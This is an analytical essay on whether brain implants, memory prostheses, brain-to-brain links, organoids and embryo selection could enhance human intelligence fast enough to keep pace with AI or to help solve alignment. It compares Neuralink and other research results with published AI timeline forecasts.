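Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, up from 10.39, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so the record would mean about 69 correct clicks a minute with no mistakes. People using an ordinary mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). These are all Neuralink's own measurements, and Chip.pl warns against comparing them with results from laboratories that use other tasks.

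The most thorough test of a speech implant was with Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023 a surgeon implanted four small arrays with 256 electrodes in his brain, according to UC Davis Health (2026). Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. When researchers gave him sentences to say, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right.

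Neuralink has reported that one participant reached a higher speed in the first week of use. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that the company hasn't published a peer-reviewed paper or described the test. The table compares these results with figures from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* and with results from an implant that reads attempted finger movements, described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

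| Method | Words per minute | Vocabulary or errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech, fastest in the review | 78 | 1,024-word vocabulary |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink | 75 | 125,000-word vocabulary, 5.8% of words wrong |
| Attempted speech, Harrell at home | 56 | 125,000-word vocabulary in formal tests |
| Attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.6% of words wrong |
| Ordinary typing on a phone | 36 | |
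| Ordinary conversation | 160 | |

Altman's Merge Labs plans to connect to neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by ultrasound, which travels deep into tissue. Its funding round raised roughly $250 million in total, with OpenAI as the largest single investor (Rienzo, 2026, *Merge Labs*).

The company hasn't said exactly which molecules it will use. One of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro of Caltech, has worked for years on gas-filled protein shells that reflect ultrasound, which some microbes make in order to float. Neurons that made these shells could become visible to a scanner, but someone would have to get the genes for them into the neurons, which is also what makes it hard to edit an adult's brain. Rienzo describes the technology as requiring no surgery. But in its statement, the company promises only to avoid implants in brain tissue, so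 it could still put a device in the skull.

Existing ultrasound methods that track blood flow are also slow, because blood vessels respond about a second after neurons fire. Ultrasound might reach many more neurons than 64 threads can, but Merge Labs had no working product when it announced its research programme in January 2026.

### Is slow output what separates people from AI?

Musk's main argument for implants is that they would speed up communication. He says a phone already gives its owner a second memory and access to most published knowledge, but the owner has to operate it with two thumbs. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he put a person's average output over a whole day at less than one bit per second. This is about right, since someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at roughly five bits per word, produces 80,000 bits in 86,400 seconds. Musk compared an AI communicating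 with people to a person trying to converse with a tree, and he hopes that faster communication will keep human wishes connected to what machines do.

This assumes that people have much more to say than their thumbs can deliver. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, challenged the assumption in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimated how much information people's actions carry:

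information = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) measures the variety of actions a person takes, and H(A|C) measures the variety that remains once the circumstances that determine the right action are known. Subtracting H(A|C) from H(A) removes meaningless variation, such as small differences in how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

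People process information at similar rates in other activities. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. An expert who studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in nearly 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also found higher figures, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, partly because researchers count information in different ways. By the method they used for typing, conversation at 160 words a minute comes to about 13 bits per second and Neuralink's speech result to about 6. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can already handle.

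Neuralink's results so far fit this prediction. Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 154 of his electrodes (15 per cent) active, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Two years later, after the company had improved its surgery and trained its software on 50,000 hours of recordings, the record was only 19 per cent higher. The two scores came from different people, and clicking on squares has limits of its own, but a shortage of electrodes doesn't seem to be holding the scores down.

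Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims a rate of more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, at least ten times Neuralink's rates. But this was a benchmark of the hardware. *Preclinical Neural Signal Stability* explains that the company did its animal testing in the hearing area of sheep's brains, and experimenters can play sounds to a sheep as fast as they like. Extracting 200 bits per second about what a sheep hears doesn't mean that a person could communicate at that rate.

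In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out the constant control of the body. A person crossing rough ground adjusts dozens of muscles from moment to moment, and none of this appears in a count of keystrokes. They are right that the brain as a whole processes more than 10 bits of useful information per second. But this doesn't support Musk's argument, because the extra information concerns balance and muscle tension, which is of little use for telling a machine what someone wants.

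A better argument for faster output is that some thoughts are hard to put into words or clicks. An architect may picture a staircase in a moment but need an hour to draw it. An implant that could export the picture would save her most of that hour. But mental images often contain less detail than they seem to. Someone who vividly imagines a tiger usually can't count its stripes, and the architect works out many details only as she draws.

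Slow output also matters less when it goes to a capable AI system, because a dozen words can start hours of work. Neuralink is testing a feature that lets a user summon Grok, the AI system made by another of Musk's companies, by thinking "Hey Neuralink", and then have it carry out a task on the computer. Like the owner of Lem's amplifier, the user controls more this way without understanding more.

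### The brain's "data format"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to advanced AI research, reject the hope that an implant could load knowledge into the brain faster than anyone can read. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that screens already send information into the brain, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing text. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge properly with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from decoding the "data format" in which the brain holds them.

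Delivering text to the brain faster would save little time for the reader of the ten-million-line proof. She spends a minute on each line, but reading a twelve-word line at 250 words a minute takes only three seconds. She spends the other 57 seconds thinking. If an implant put each line into her head instantly, she would finish in 79 years instead of 83.

Work on movement gives some idea of how hard the format problem is. Movement is among the brain's best understood functions, and engineers can check a decoder against a target on a screen. Even so, Neuralink has to calibrate its software for each user, and Chip.pl reports that models trained on pooled data from several participants had not yet improved live performance. Beliefs are much harder. Engineers can't ask a user to shift a belief in a particular direction, as they can with a movement, and the belief that Paris is the capital of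 France presumably depends on connections among neurons that differ from one brain to the next.

The first of two replies to Yudkowsky and Soares is that the brain can sometimes learn the format for itself. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about two dozen electrodes, and the signal sounds harsh and strange to many people at first. Yet most adults who lost their hearing after learning to talk come to understand speech through it, and engineers didn't have to work out how the brain represents words to make this possible. But the implant uses a pathway that already carries sound, and these adults already know a language. A device that delivered a superintelligence's concepts would have no such pathway to use. To get round this, Vinge suggested connecting the device while the brain is still forming, which would mean experimenting on children.

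The other reply is that scientists have already written simple memories into animals' brains. Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, labelled the neurons that were active while mice explored a harmless box. They later switched those neurons on with light while shocking the mice in a different box, and the mice became afraid of the harmless one. Wenchan Zhao and colleagues (2019) went further with young zebra finches that had never heard an adult sing. They activated a connection in the birds' song circuits with short or long pulses of light, and the birds grew up singing notes of matching length.

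These experiments show that researchers can write information into a brain. But the mouse experiment used neurons that had already been selected by the mouse's own experience, and the finches learned only how long a note should last. Teaching a person algebra this way would require millions of coordinated changes, and nobody knows what they are. An AI might work them out from recordings of brain activity, but people who relied on it would be letting the AI determine what is written into a human mind.

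### Memory prostheses

Better memory would help people follow long arguments, and an implant may be able to improve it without anyone knowing what a memory contains. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which helps form new memories. Doctors were using the electrodes to locate the patients' seizures.

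The team recorded neurons while each patient memorised images. In the hippocampus, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. The researchers used trials in which the patient later remembered correctly to build a mathematical model that predicted the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3. During new trials, they stimulated the hippocampus with the pattern that the model predicted for successful memory, so the device strengthened a code that came from the patient's own brain.

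Patients then had to pick from several images the one they had just seen. Stimulation improved their performance by 37 per cent over their baseline. In a longer test, with photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, the improvement was 35 per cent. These are relative gains, so someone who normally got 50 out of 100 right would get about 68.

A follow-up by Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues (2024) tested a different method in 14 adults. The researchers looked for a fixed pattern of activity that went with remembering a category of picture, such as animals or buildings, rather than predicting activity from moment to moment. They then used that pattern to stimulate the hippocampus. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. In patients with poor memory who received stimulation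 on both sides of the brain, memory changed in 37.9 per cent of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

Other groups have had mixed results. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 epilepsy patients and found that it made memory worse. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated an area on the side of the brain in 25 patients, but only when software predicted that the patient was about to forget a word. Recall rose by 15 per cent. The effect evidently depends heavily on where and when the brain is stimulated.

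The patients in all these studies had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and the gains tended to be largest where memory was weak. A healthy hippocampus may have less room for improvement. A prosthesis that worked in healthy people could help someone reading a long proof remember its early parts, but it would only strengthen memories of what they had already taken in.

### Adding connections inside one brain

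Benson-Tilsen dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces as a route to much higher intelligence, because programmers don't know how to write software that transforms signals in ways a mind would find useful. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he proposes connecting neurons to other neurons instead. Surgeons would place electrodes in several brain areas, and wires would carry signals between those with few natural connections. The neurons at each end would learn to use the link, so nobody would need to know the data format.

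He thinks this might work because white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Wiring uses a lot of space and energy, so so much of it probably wouldn't have evolved unless it was valuable. He guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would require more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than ten thousand.

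No experiment supports the figure of a million, and there is evidence that long-range connections matter less than he supposes. A bundle of about 200 million fibres joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons have cut it in some patients with severe epilepsy, and these patients mostly kept their ordinary verbal intelligence, though careful tests showed that information available to one half was sometimes unavailable to the other. If losing 200 million connections does so little to verbal intelligence, adding one million might not do much either. But those patients' brains had formed with the connections in place, and new links might join areas that gain more from working together.

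The closest experiment restored a lost function rather than improving a healthy brain. In *Restoration of function after brain damage using a neural prosthesis* (2013), David Guggenmos and colleagues damaged the part of rats' brains that controls the forelimb, then fitted a device that detected firing in one undamaged area and immediately stimulated another. This single artificial link bypassed the injury, and within about two weeks the rats could reach for food nearly as well as before.

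A million electrodes would also be dangerous with current methods. At Neuralink's 16 electrodes per thread, they would need 62,500 threads. Benson-Tilsen notes that today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record. If each electrode killed a hundred neurons, a million would kill 100 million, about 0.1 per cent of the brain's total. That number may matter less than where the neurons die, which would be in the areas the implant was supposed to improve, and the damage to blood vessels, since every thread might tear one.

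Neuralink had reported no serious device-related harm in its first 21 participants, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. Those participants had about 1,344 threads in total, too few to rule out a one in 450 risk of injury per thread. At that rate, 62,500 threads would cause about 140 injuries in one person. Musk promised in January 2026 that the next implant would have three times the capability of the current one. If that means three times as many electrodes, it would still have only about 3,000.

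Neurons may also learn less through artificial connections than through natural ones. At a natural connection, the receiving neuron often sends back chemical signals that help adjust the connection's strength, but electrodes don't carry those signals.

### Linking one brain to another

Benson-Tilsen thinks that linking two people's brains might bring benefits with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. Each person would gain access to another working mind, including information that the other person can't easily put into words. He isn't sure that the link would make them much better at hard philosophical problems.

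Existing links between people's brains are very slow. In *BrainNet* (2019), Linxing Jiang, Andrea Stocco and colleagues connected three healthy people at a time to play a simplified version of Tetris. Two senders could see the whole screen. The receiver could see the falling block but not the gap it had to fit, and had to decide whether to rotate it.

To send "yes" or "no", each sender looked at one of two lights flashing at different speeds. Electrodes on the scalp detected which rhythm appeared in the sender's brain activity. A magnetic coil then sent a pulse to the visual area of the receiver's brain. A strong pulse made the receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate", and a weak one produced no flash. After the receiver chose, the senders could see the result and send a second answer to correct any mistake.

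The system transmitted only a yes-or-no answer from each sender in each round, not thoughts or pictures. Five groups of three people, each with two senders and a receiver, got an average of 81.25 per cent of the decisions right. If both answers were equally likely, that accuracy means each trial conveyed about 0.3 bits of information about the right answer. Each trial took many seconds of effort, longer than saying "yes" aloud. When the researchers made one sender's signals unreliable, the receivers learned to give more weight to the other sender, as people do in conversation.

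Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. This suggests that two brains that develop together can learn to share signals. There is no sign that the link has made either twin unusually good at reasoning, but such an effect would be hard to detect because their brains differ from other people's in so many ways.

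### Growing more brain

A different approach is to add neurons. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) used a mathematical model to compare implants with brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura reasonably assumes that the brain can't exchange more information with an external machine than the brain itself can process, however powerful the machine is. This limits how much an implant can help, while extra tissue raises the limit by adding to the brain.

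The model includes no experiments, and it gets this result by assuming that tissue can grow without limit and that its capacity simply adds to the brain's. The original brain would also have to exchange information with the new tissue, and the same limit should apply to that exchange unless the two grew together so closely that they worked as one. Adding neurons doesn't reliably add intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

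In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Omer Revah and colleagues describe putting human organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue grew to fill about a third of one side of the brain, and some of its neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. Stimulating the human neurons with light influenced the rats' search for a reward. The rats didn't get better at memory tests.

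Xiaoning Han and colleagues (2013) transplanted human glial cells, which support neurons, into newborn mice. These mice learned several tasks faster than mice that had received mouse cells. But the improvement may have come from the cells being human, and people already have human glial cells, so a similar transplant might not help them.

Surgeons have grafted neurons into people only to treat disease. In two trials published in 2025, they placed cells that make dopamine, a signalling chemical, in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, and the cells survived for at least 18 months. These cells mainly have to release dopamine, whereas neurons meant to improve thinking would have to form the right connections with millions of others, in an adult brain whose main growth ended long ago.

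Benson-Tilsen suggests transplanting more than 100 million neurons, which would add only about 0.1 per cent to a person's total. Because the skull has little room for more, he also considers keeping the extra tissue in a vat and connecting it by wire. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan and colleagues, 2022) showed that about 800,000 neurons in a dish could get slightly better at the video game Pong. A vat could hold as much tissue as anyone could keep alive, but it would need the same million-electrode connection as any other link.

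### Results in healthy people

Most of what scientists know about stimulating healthy brains comes from devices outside the skull, and the effects are small or uncertain. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect on thinking from a single session of weak direct current through the scalp. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) had a better result with alternating current in a study of 150 people aged 65 to 88. After 20 minutes of stimulation a day for four days, participants remembered more words from a list, and the benefit lasted at least a month. Memory often declines with age, so this too may be closer to repair than enhancement.

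Nobody has published an experiment in which an implant raised a healthy person's general intelligence or gave anyone a concept they could not have learned without it. Researchers have had little opportunity to try, since few doctors would open a healthy person's skull for an unproven benefit.

In 2014, Philip Kennedy, a neurologist who built some of the earliest human brain implants, had a surgeon in Belize put electrodes into the speech area of his own healthy brain. He wanted recordings from someone who could talk. He woke from the operation unable to speak, but his speech came back, and he spent several weeks recording his neurons as he said words aloud and then imagined saying them. The recordings ended when the wound failed to close and surgeons had to remove most of the device.

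## Could people be enhanced in time to keep pace with AI, or to make it safe?

Embryo selection offers only a few IQ points so far, and no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. Both methods could improve, so their value depends partly on how much time is left before AI surpasses people. It also depends on the aim, since people would have to keep pace with AI indefinitely but would need to solve alignment only once.

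### Two deadlines

In *We have to Upgrade* (March 2023), the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb estimated that people would need about 15 years to find ways of upgrading their minds, probably with brain-computer interfaces. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, in three or four years, and thought people would lose control two or three years later. By these estimates, upgrades would arrive around 2038, about nine years after people had lost control.

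McCaleb wanted more money and researchers to bring the first date forward, and hoped that slower AI research would push the second one back. He thought people would need upgrading even if AI did exactly what they asked, because cruel people would do more harm with it. He therefore thought the upgrades had to make people wiser as well as more intelligent.

He said the 15-year estimate was very uncertain, but some readers still found it far too hopeful. One replied that even a method that already worked in chimpanzees would need about 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and human trials, and that no such method existed. Another had started a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement, but had come to think substantial gains were 50 to 75 years away. They moved to AI safety, believing that the same effort would do more to delay AI than to speed up enhancement.

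Carl Shulman, who had worked with Bostrom on embryo selection, doubted in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that upgrades would keep people level with AI for more than "a few weeks or months", even if they arrived on time. He expected developers to keep improving AI while human brains stayed much the same, so the AI would soon provide almost all the ability of a person joined to it.

A simple model shows why a single improvement gains so little time. Suppose AI's ability doubles every d months, and an enhancement multiplies a person's ability by k. The enhancement then postpones the moment when AI overtakes her by

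extra time = d × log₂ k

If AI capability doubles every five months, a person who became twice as capable would gain five months on it. Becoming eight times as capable would gain 15 months, and even a thousandfold improvement would gain only about four years. Ability has no agreed unit, so these figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any steady doubling. To keep pace, a person would have to double in ability every five months too.

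On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument by comparing enhanced people with cyborg horses built from 1908 technology to compete with the Model T, the car Ford launched that year. They argue that engineers might eventually build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but not before the first racing cars or soon after, even if they had started twenty years before the first mass-market car. The engineers would have had to work around the animal's legs and lungs, while car designers could use whatever worked.

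The analogy fits people who want to compete with AI on speed. It fits less well for people who only want to use AI, because they can benefit from its speed without matching it, as a passenger does in a car. But a passenger depends on the driver, and people who gave up on keeping pace would still depend on someone to solve alignment.

Research on enhancement could even widen AI's lead over people. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge would give AI developers ideas before biologists could use it. Shulman similarly worries that scientists working on whole brain emulation would learn how small parts of the brain compute before they could copy a particular person, and that engineers might use that knowledge to build AGI first.

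### A child born in 2028

Genetic enhancement has the most predictable delay. Many scientists finish their training at about 25, an age that a child born in 2028 would reach in 2053. Benson-Tilsen prefers to allow 15 to 20 years, because he believes the mathematician John von Neumann was doing important work by about 20. By that estimate, the child might contribute between 2043 and 2048.

But she would have only the small gain parents can buy today. One participant in the discussion below Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might produce much stronger methods in 5 to 10 years. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) The first strongly enhanced children would then be born between about 2032 and 2037 and turn 25 between about 2057 and 2062. Another guessed about 50 years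 in all, expecting that a lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried larger changes.

The most recent major AI forecast leaves no time to enhance people for either purpose. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

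Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, a wide range for such a specific forecast to rest on. The forecasters published in a hurry and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

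Other forecasters define the milestone differently and expect it later. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools public predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Such a system must pass a two-hour conversation test and assemble a complicated model car, among other tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

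The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and received usable answers from 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds that it would happen by 2098.

| Milestone | Central forecast | Age of a child born in 2028 |
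|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Not yet born |
| First general AI system | 2032 | 4 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 14 |
| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals (superforecasters) | 2047 | 19 |
| The same (experts) | 2050 | 22 |
| Every occupation open to automation | 2098 | 70 |

She would have reached 25 only by the last of these dates, which is also the hardest to take at face value. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap between the two answers suggests that the question's wording strongly affected them. The survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that AI Impacts sampled.

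Recent experience is a reason to shift the later forecasts to earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months of progress is limited evidence about what will happen by 2047.

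There is also evidence against the earliest dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, and warns against any plan that works only if AI arrives then or only if it arrives later.

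For a method that takes decades, the chance that AI arrives very late matters more than the central estimate of when it will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, gives three forecasts of when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The central dates ranged only from November 2027 to January 2030, but Kokotajlo was 90 per cent sure that it would happen by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland's forecast implies a one in ten chance that a child born in 2028 would be at least 42 before AI reached even this point, while Kokotajlo's implies a 90 per cent chance that AI would reach it before the child turned three.

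Those estimates came before the METR report, and the forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's central date for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that change this quickly can't justify great confidence that a 25-year project will finish too late, but they also give no reason to count on it finishing in time.

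### What AI could speed up

AI could help biologists find the genetic variants that affect the brain, design safer edits and interpret recordings from implants, but it could not make a child grow up faster. Suppose a strong genetic method needs ten years of research, followed by a year for conception and pregnancy and 25 years for the child to become a scientist, for a total of 36 years. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would still be 27 years.

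AI might also reduce the need for testing. Benson-Tilsen argues that researchers don't have to follow enhanced people through life before using a genetic method widely, because billions of people already show what ordinary variants do. This is reasonable for small changes, but there are no people to study with changes far beyond the existing range, so an AI's predictions about them couldn't be confirmed until some enhanced children had grown up.

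Enhancing adults avoids the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it would also take decades unless it received funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it helps people solve hard conceptual problems. A volunteer might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking after a treatment, and repeated intelligence tests would be misleading because people improve with practice.

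Today's brain implants have about a thousand electrodes, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a million might be necessary. Getting there would take three tenfold increases. If each took three years, engineers would have the device around the end of 2035, and only then could they start to find out whether it made anyone more intelligent. AI could shorten the design work, and researchers could run several trials at once. But every volunteer would still need time to recover from surgery and learn to use the implant, and researchers would have to check that any benefit lasted.

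An AI that could speed up biology this much might already be almost as capable as the AI that people hoped to keep up with. Shulman expects advanced AGI to develop whole brain emulation quickly, but that would help only after AGI had arrived.

### Smarter researchers for alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares reject enhancement as a way to keep pace with AI, but favour it as a way to solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that alignment is probably solvable but people are bad at telling whether they have solved it. Alchemists, for example, believed they were learning to turn lead into gold, and felt much as people do when they really understand something. Their mistakes were survivable, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar mistake about a superintelligence would kill everyone.

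They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would. They also cite Einstein as someone who reached the right theory, general relativity, from very little evidence. They don't want to leave the work to AI, because an AI able to solve the problem would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and people could not check its answer. Modestly enhanced humans, by contrast, would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

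The case for enhancement is weakest where it assumes that more intelligent people are better at knowing when they are wrong. Isaac Newton, one of the most capable scientists in history, wrote about a million words on alchemy. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich, in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), found that people who did better on tests of thinking ability were no better at recognising their own biases. People far above the normal range might be different, but if self-criticism is a largely separate ability, selecting embryos for IQ could produce people who are better at developing ideas but little better at noticing when those ideas are wrong.

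Everyone else would also have to decide whether to trust the solution. Ordinary experts might not be able to follow it, so they would have to judge the researchers by their earlier successes, their agreement with one another and the parts of the work that others could check. Shared human motives would make deception less likely but wouldn't rule out mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced researchers might also try to seize power. They suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and giving them a well-designed institution to work in.

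They insist on halting frontier AI development first, because they expect even a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades. The condition for success can be written as an inequality. Let A be the years ordinary researchers would need to solve alignment and C the years developers would need to build a superintelligence. If enhancement makes alignment research t times faster and AI research s times faster, alignment comes first only when

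A / t < C / s

Suppose solving alignment would take 40 years and building a superintelligence would take 20. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, the times would fall to 20 and 10 years. The superintelligence would still come first, and the disaster would come ten years sooner. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment work more than twice as much as it sped up AI development.

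A halt would give researchers more time. In the same example, stopping AI development for 30 years would give ordinary researchers 50 years to do 40 years' work, so they would need no enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares want both a halt and enhancement because they doubt that people as they are could solve the problem in any realistic amount of time. If they are right, a halt alone would only postpone the danger. They also say that people who dislike enhancement can support the halt and argue about the rest later.

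Implants might also contribute to a halt without making anyone more intelligent. Shulman suggests that a mind-reading device could let the American and Chinese leaders confirm that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI. Both leaders would have to trust the device.

### Why more intelligence might lower the risk

Benson-Tilsen believes that enhancement would make a disaster less likely even if everyone could have it. One of his main arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 1* uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in *The Reversal Test* (2006) as a check on people's attachment to the status quo. Someone who thinks increasing a quantity would be bad should ask whether reducing it would be good. If both changes seem bad, they should explain why the present amount is best.

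Benson-Tilsen applies the test by arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest possible. He concludes that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk, but admits that this is not a real proof.

The first step is open to doubt. If people had been somewhat less capable over the past century, they might never have learned to build computers, let alone AI. They would have been poorer and worse at dealing with disease, but they might have been safer from AI. The present level of intelligence may also be preferable to a higher one because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are. Benson-Tilsen himself points out that a rapid change could therefore weaken a society's ability to control dangerous technology.

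His other main argument is that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. Making nuclear fuel melt down is easier than getting usable power from it. Developers can also try again whenever an AI fails to work, but they may get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. Extra brainpower should therefore help people who are trying to do good more than it helps careless people.

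But anyone building a superintelligence, safe or not, still needs ideas that nobody has yet. If a safe one needs those ideas plus several more, an unsafe one will tend to come first, and smarter people could build it sooner. So although the argument shows why safety needs intelligence, it doesn't show that enhancing people would lead to a safe superintelligence first.

Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI, since a society with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to take the risk. A critic in the discussion of his 2026 post *New cause area* replied that companies pursue AGI because they think they can build it and expect it to be cheaper than the cleverest people and to arrive much sooner. The timing supports the critic, since children who will start work in the 2050s offer little to an investor choosing between projects today.

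### How it might raise the risk

Benson-Tilsen has also written a long list of reasons why he could be wrong. In it he assumes that anyone can have the enhancement, because he thinks limiting it to a chosen group would be unfair and probably impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, imagine a selected team. Most enhanced people would presumably choose their work for interest, pay and status, as other clever people do, and AI research offers plenty of all three.

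He distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so higher intelligence would directly speed it up more. It is also harder to control, because inspectors can find a data centre by its chips, electricity use and heat but can't easily find a few theorists with ordinary computers.

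Enhancing people's intelligence creates a serious problem for a plan that begins with a halt to AI development. Governments would find it easiest to stop the research that benefits least from intelligence. Meanwhile, a generation of exceptional theorists would be growing up, and some of them might discover how to build a superintelligence without a large data centre. The halt would have to last until these theorists had solved alignment, but such discoveries would make it harder to enforce.

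Enhancement would probably help research more than it would help regulation. Campaigners already know how to explain the dangers of AI, but doing so takes a lot of work, and legislators need time to absorb the argument and negotiate. Germline enhancement would not help legislators and voters who are already alive. Enhanced researchers could therefore get further ahead of the people meant to restrain them.

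Extra talent may also speed up AI development more than alignment. AI developers can try many ideas at once and quickly see which ones work. Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment researchers first have to understand why many earlier approaches failed, and that the systems that matter most don't exist yet. He concludes that a few extremely intelligent people would help alignment, while a larger number of moderately intelligent people would mainly help AI development. If so, services that add a few IQ points to many children could leave alignment further behind.

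McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, thinks enhancing people might help alignment more than it speeds up AI development. Developers could build a superintelligence by trial and error, he argues, but making one safe may require foresight, planning and mathematical ability, which enhanced people would have more of. He and Benson-Tilsen agree that alignment depends on rare insight, but disagree about whether enhancement would supply enough of it to outweigh the boost to AI. No experiment has compared the two effects.

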